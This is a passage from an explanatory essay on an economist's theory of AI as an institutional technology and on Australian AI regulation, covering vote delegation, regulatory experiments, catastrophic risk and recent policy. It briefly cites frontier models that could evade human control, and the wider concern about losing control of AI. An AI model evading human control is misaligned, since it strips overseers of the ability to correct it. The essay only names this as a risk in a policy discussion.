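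The gains may also go to whoever supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent that a shopper brings to a platform with one that the platform lends out. The platform's agent may work better there but steer the shopper towards what the platform wants to sell. On the sellers' side, Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations after 2017. Lower transaction costs therefore don't guarantee that prices will carry the information Hayek valued them for.

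### Votes and governments

Allen's work on political bodies begins with voting. In *Cryptodemocracy* (2019), Allen, Berg and their RMIT colleague Aaron Lane treat the vote as a right that its holder can transfer, with a blockchain to record who holds it. A member of a large club, for example, might lend her vote on finances to an accountant and her vote on the grounds to a gardener, and later take both back. With paper ballots, somebody would have to track every loan, a coordination cost that a shared ledger could lower.

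*The Exchange Theory of Web3 Governance* (2023), which Allen, Berg, Lane, Trent MacDonald and Potts published in the journal *Kyklos*, studies organisations that run on blockchains. In many of them, members can buy and sell digital tokens that carry votes. The paper analyses their governance as a form of exchange, an approach that goes back to the economist James Buchanan's work on politics.

Both works are about blockchain, and AI is relevant only through the later thesis that the two technologies reinforce each other. Under that thesis, the club member could lend her votes to an AI agent, which would read every proposal and vote as she had instructed. Few people have time to read them all, so this could make voting better informed. But some voters change their minds by arguing with one another, and an agent following last year's instructions would not reflect those changes.

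Transferable votes are easier to buy, a problem that is older than AI and that AI does not solve. A secret ballot discourages bribery because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. If the seller can transfer the vote itself, the buyer no longer has to trust the seller. This may be acceptable in a company, since investors already buy shares that carry votes, but in a national election it would let the rich buy power.

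Elections also have to count people, whereas a blockchain can count tokens without knowing who owns them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents will make it harder to detect one person operating many false identities. One remedy they discuss is a system that scans people's irises to establish that each is a unique human, though it would need mass adoption to work well.

A government might instead use AI to plan the economy, but Davidson argues that this would fail. He uses Kiesling's example of a can of sparkling water. She couldn't say what she would pay for one without knowing the circumstances. She finds out when she is at an airport with a free water fountain nearby, or has just walked five miles in the heat. A planner can't collect that knowledge beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. Some of Davidson's other arguments rest on the limits of 2023 models and are weaker now, but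 this one doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

Davidson also thinks AI is more likely to improve existing institutions than to produce entirely new ones. His disagreement with Allen's broader expectations is notable because he helped develop the theory of blockchain as an institutional technology. They disagree only partly, since Allen expects new institutions to come from AI combined with other technologies.

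The theory also does not imply that governments will have less to do. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets rely on states to establish who people are. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames to tax its subjects, and firms today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable registration system, and Hadfield and Koh think building one will be essential.

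## What does the argument imply for governing AI?

Only a government could make every AI agent register, but Allen doubts that governments can keep up with the technology. He told his Jakarta audience that laws, policy settings and public service systems were already falling behind, and that the supertransition would make the problem worse. According to RMIT University, he said there would be a need for "new mechanisms to evolve regulatory frameworks". His submission to the New South Wales parliament and a 2026 interview give a better idea of what he has in mind.

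Allen, Berg and Davidson had taken a more radical position in *The New Technologies of Freedom* (2020). They counted AI among the tools people can use to protect their property, privacy and speech, and they urged the "liberty movement" to build free institutions without asking the state's permission. The book was a joint project with the Mannkal Economic Education Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government. Readers who don't share those politics can still take Allen's later policy advice seriously, because it rests mainly on a claim about what regulators can know.

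### The case against early rules

If people discover good institutions by trying them, a regulator can't know beforehand which ones will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each possible rule for some use of AI is worth between 0 and 100, that every value is equally likely, and that nobody can tell how good a rule is without trying it. If *n* places each try a different rule and everyone then copies the best, the expected result is

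*100n/(n + 1)*

Trying one rule yields 50 on average, while the best of three yields 75 and the best of ten yields about 91. A regulator who imposes a single rule on everyone at the start loses the gain from trying several. This calculation assumes that people can recognise the best rule, that they are free to switch to it, and that the rules that fail do little damage.

Allen adds a political reason for waiting. In his interview with the Digital Economy Council of Australia, he said that the harms of a new technology are easier to see than its benefits. People can count the journalists who lose their jobs, but when smartphones arrived nobody pictured ordering a ride or a meal on one. Businesses that stay out of Australia because of its rules also go unnoticed. Officials who respond sensibly to each visible harm may therefore end up with too many rules.

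In their 2023 submission, Allen and colleagues made the same point against the precautionary principle, which they said gives too much weight to present harms and too little to future benefits. In describing it this way, they assume what they need to show. The principle usually means that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat, and whether this gives harm too much weight depends on the threat.

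They made a stronger case about licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had proposed to the US Congress that May. They warned of "regulatory lock-in and capture". Suppose a licence to release a model costs $10 million in testing and paperwork. A company that spends $1 billion on the model can easily pay that, but a group of volunteers with $5 million can't. The licensed companies then have a reason to defend licensing, and they know more about the technology than the officials who run the scheme. Allen and colleagues feared that this could concentrate power in the industry.

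They preferred to leave more of the correcting to users. People who use chatbots learn to check for invented facts, and they can ask of any bias, "biased compared to what?" It is sensible to compare an AI system that screens job applicants unfairly with the manager it replaces, since the system may still be fairer, but someone has to make the comparison.

### What Allen would do instead

Allen told the council that much of the real AI policy lies in rules that keep AI from being used. He said most people take AI policy to mean regulating the underlying models, which he called a "distraction". Rules may require a financial adviser, for instance, to have a human check each piece of personal advice, which removes much of the saving from automating it. He also said that if an AI system developed an important new drug tomorrow, Australians would wait years for approval to use it. He accepted that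 there are "absolutely risks" in moving faster.

One of Allen's remedies is a broader regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that firms can try a product on a limited scale. He said that very few firms use Australia's. It is hard to get into, firms reveal what they know to the regulator, and they can't be sure what happens when the trial ends. He would like sandboxes to resemble special economic zones, with substantially different laws. He also wishes the rules differed more between Australia's states, so that companies could choose between them, as American technology companies do. But an AI service operating under one state's lenient law can have customers in all the others, so the state that runs the experiment may not suffer if it fails.

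Allen wants rules that evolve quickly, but he wants officials to have little discretion to change them. Australia has increasingly let officials change rules without going back to parliament. Its eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harm, is an example. Allen grants that this is quicker, but he dislikes it because he thinks it makes policy more populist, since officials can act on a week's bad headlines without a parliamentary debate. A sandbox with a fixed end date would meet both of his aims, as would a law that expires unless parliament renews it, but neither is a general system for updating the law.

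People can also write rules for themselves. Berg, Davidson and Potts, writing without Allen, developed this idea for AI in a 2023 paper on why generative AI needs blockchain. They call large language models "chaotic robots" because the models' outputs are unpredictable and may not match what users intended. According to Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain ‘chaotic robots’*, their solution is to let users create the rules that govern models connected in a system.

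For example, an office might let a model prepare payments but keep the money in a smart contract that pays only approved suppliers, up to $2,000 a day. The model can't pay anyone else through that contract, however strangely it behaves. An ordinary bank account can have the same limits, so a blockchain is useful mainly when several organisations are involved and none wants another to control the settings. A blockchain also governs only what passes through it, so the model could still email the office's client list to a competitor.

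Political economists call the wider arrangement polycentric governance, in which many public and private decision-making centres overlap and no single authority controls them all. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on shared resources, found that farmers and fishers often managed water and fish stocks well under their own rules, with larger bodies handling problems that local ones couldn't. For AI-written financial advice, the centres might be the firm, its insurer, a professional body, the regulator and the courts. If the insurer sees more claims against firms that skip human checks, it can raise their premiums long before parliament passes a law. Polycentric governance fits Allen's theory well, though his own proposals are more about relaxing rules than assigning powers to each centre.

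### When an error can't be undone

The earlier calculation changes if a trial can go badly wrong. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the gains for everyone and costs a further *L*. The expected result of *n* trials becomes

*0.99ⁿ × 100n/(n + 1) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × L*

With one trial this comes to about 49.5 − 0.01*L*, and with ten to about 82.2 − 0.096*L*. Ten trials are better only while *L* is below about 380, roughly four times the value of a perfect rule. If the people running the trials bear only a tenth of the loss, they will prefer ten until *L* reaches about 3,800. Experimenting is therefore a good policy for mistakes that people can bear and reverse, but a poor one for large mistakes whose losses fall on others.

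Even reversible mistakes can last a long time when they harm outsiders. Allen said in the interview that Australia still has a "hangover" from Robodebt, which could hold back the use of AI in government for years. Robodebt was a welfare debt scheme that used simple arithmetic, not AI. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, so somebody who earned $26,000 in six months and then lost her job appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight while she was on benefits. The government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Complaints were widespread by early 2017, but the government didn't abandon the method until late 2019. Allen and colleagues recommend scepticism to users of AI, but it didn't help the people who saw this error, because they had no power to correct it.

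The Senate inquiry into AI heard a similar worry about disability support. According to a submission quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (2024), systems built around statistical norms have difficulty with people who are statistically unusual. An agency could be satisfied with such a system for years because it works for most applicants.

When harms are reversible, defenders of Allen's approach can reasonably reply that a regulator's rule is also a trial, and that a bad rule does more damage than a bad local experiment because it applies to everyone at once. Trials can also begin small. Drug companies give a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers before they give it to thousands, so the approval process Allen complains about is a way of experimenting safely. Its delays may still be too long, but his example supports improving the stages more than removing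 them.

This reply is weaker for the most dangerous AI models. The Senate report describes "frontier" models as ones whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety, for example by helping people design chemical weapons or by evading human control. Allen and colleagues want open models to flourish because they keep the market competitive, which is reasonable for most models. But if a developer openly releases a model that could help someone make a weapon, the experiment can't be stopped, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

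Allen's policy statements don't deal with this problem. The 2023 submission cites the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, but it discusses only hallucinations, bias, work and competition, not the letter's concern about losing control of AI. In the 2026 interview Allen said nothing about catastrophic misuse or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The Senate report quotes Allen, Berg and Lane on bias and hallucinations, but relies on another group, Good Ancestors Policy, for its account of catastrophic risk.

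Allen has written about the subject before. Davidson, after noting that most advanced AIs in popular culture are villains bent on destroying humanity, refers readers to his 2020 book with Allen and Berg for "the dangers AI may pose to humans". Berg, Davidson and Potts address alignment in a limited sense, since their rules are meant to restrain models that don't do what users want, but they say their solution doesn't require thinking about safety on a "civilisational timescale". Allen's later statements don't discuss the risk. That isn't evidence that he thinks it is small, but it leaves his advice without an argument about the risk, which is where it most needs one.

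Allen's point about visible harms and unseen benefits can't fill the gap, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened is also unseen. Supporters of a pause could say that voters notice a useful chatbot today and overlook a small chance of disaster later.

King and Abramson (2025), in *Regulating AI the right way*, estimate that AI will benefit Australia by $116 billion over the next decade, a figure they call relatively conservative. A year's delay would then cost very roughly $11.6 billion. A delay that lowered the chance of a disaster by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $1.16 trillion, less than half of Australia's annual output. However, a delay in Australia alone would do little to lower the risk from models that companies build in America or China. That supports Allen's view that Australian policy should focus on how people use AI. It also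 means that policy experiments by individual states or countries can't control the largest risks, and that some of the overlapping authorities in a polycentric system would have to be international.

### Power and public institutions

Selection among institutions works only if people can leave the bad ones. If a single company's AI agents run a country's hospitals, banks and ministries, the government may be unable to discipline the company without shutting down its own services. The company can then use that dependence to influence the rules it operates under.

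Allen and colleagues treat concentrated power as a danger of regulation. When discussing the danger that power could concentrate without regulation, Allen told the council that digital markets change quickly. He said that four years earlier it was extremely hard to imagine AI disrupting search, which had one hugely dominant company, but that he now does most of his searching on AI platforms. This is fair evidence that a dominant company can lose market share, but weaker evidence that power will disperse, since three or four other large companies could take its place.

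Lock-in can also come from a supplier. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* warns that once an organisation has built a single AI provider into all its work, switching becomes prohibitively costly. On Allen's theory, this should be as worrying as lock-in by statute, because both stop people from adopting something better. It is a reason to support rules that make it easy to leave a provider, such as requiring providers to let customers take their data and their agents' instructions to a rival. Allen is wary of the competition laws that might contain such rules, because he expects them to give still more power to officials outside parliament.

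AI could also weaken institutions that nobody set out to replace. A local newspaper sells stories, but it also sends someone to council meetings, trains young reporters and makes officials expect questions. If readers get the same facts from an AI summary, the paper loses its income, and residents may not notice what else it did until it has closed. Starting another could then be hard, because the town may have nobody left who knows how to run one.

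Allen has discussed this case, though as a question about platforms. Since 2021 Australia has used a bargaining code to make large technology companies pay news publishers, and he fears that the scheme will spread to AI companies. He objects to punishing a newcomer with a popular product to prop up a failing business, and compares it to charging Uber passengers to compensate taxi drivers. For those who want to fund journalism, he thinks a general tax would be more coherent than a charge on companies people dislike, though he considers the tax a bad idea too.

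He is right that such a charge may preserve publishers without preserving reporting at council meetings, but he doesn't say who would pay for that reporting. Some economists in the Austrian tradition give this problem more weight. *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* combines Austrian arguments for decentralised coordination with later work on "perverse emergent orders", which are patterns that nobody designed and that serve people badly.

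### Australia since the National AI Plan

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping, but it later abandoned them. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mostly on existing laws. *Is Australia's light-touch approach to regulating AI innovative or insufficient?* (Sinha, 2025) described this approach as building first and regulating later. The government also dropped a proposed advisory body of AI experts, and an article from the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, noted in March 2026 that the plan's AI Safety Institute was still recruiting staff.

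Allen was "happy" that the guardrails never happened, because he thought they would have shut down a lot of innovation. But the plan isn't quite what he asked for, because it relies on existing frameworks, which he had said in Jakarta couldn't cope. Dropping a rule also doesn't create an experiment by itself, because somebody still has to record what happens and compare it with an alternative.

The government also thinks of the technology differently from Allen, comparing AI to electricity, the standard example of a general purpose technology, in its response to the Senate inquiry (Australian Government, 2026). Allen and colleagues also called generative AI a general purpose technology in 2023. But by 2026 Allen was telling the council that it was a mistake to see a digital economy as an industrial one with more computers, because digital money, identity and contracts change how people build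 businesses. The Lowy Institute's *AI regulation answers the wrong question* similarly argues that the real challenge is building the institutions a new economy requires.

On 15 July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national framework for AI, an Office of AI in his own department and mandatory standards for data centres, with legislation to follow in 2027. Pearls and Irritations' *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* called this a retreat from protecting people, presented as progress. In RMIT's *Why Australia’s new office marks a turning point for AI governance*, Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences at Allen's university, welcomed the stronger oversight. Allen had wanted quicker approvals for data centres, preferably through a single office. The new standards could help or hinder that, depending on how much they add to the existing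 layers of regulation.

Parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. By October, a parliamentary inquiry was examining "OpenAI's government data hacks" and the industry's use of creative work, according to a press report quoted in MacroBusiness' *AI eats the children* (2026). A breach of government data can harm people who have never used an AI product, and neither a sandbox nor a user's own rules would protect them.

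Fewer rules could also slow adoption. In a 2023 discussion paper, which the Senate report cites, the government attributed Australia's low use of AI partly to low public trust. According to a Lowy Institute commentary on the launch of the National AI Plan, delay in clarifying the rules for software that manages workers would quickly erode trust. If distrust is a large barrier to adoption, some of the guardrails Allen opposed might have served the purpose he cares about. One could test this by comparing how fast similar firms adopt AI in industries with and without clear rules on its use.

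A modest Australian rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026 could provide some of the information. Organisations covered by the country's privacy principles will have to disclose what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions and what kinds of decisions they automate. They may still use systems that nobody can explain, but researchers, journalists and competitors will be able to see where organisations use automated decisions, which is a first step towards finding out which of them work.
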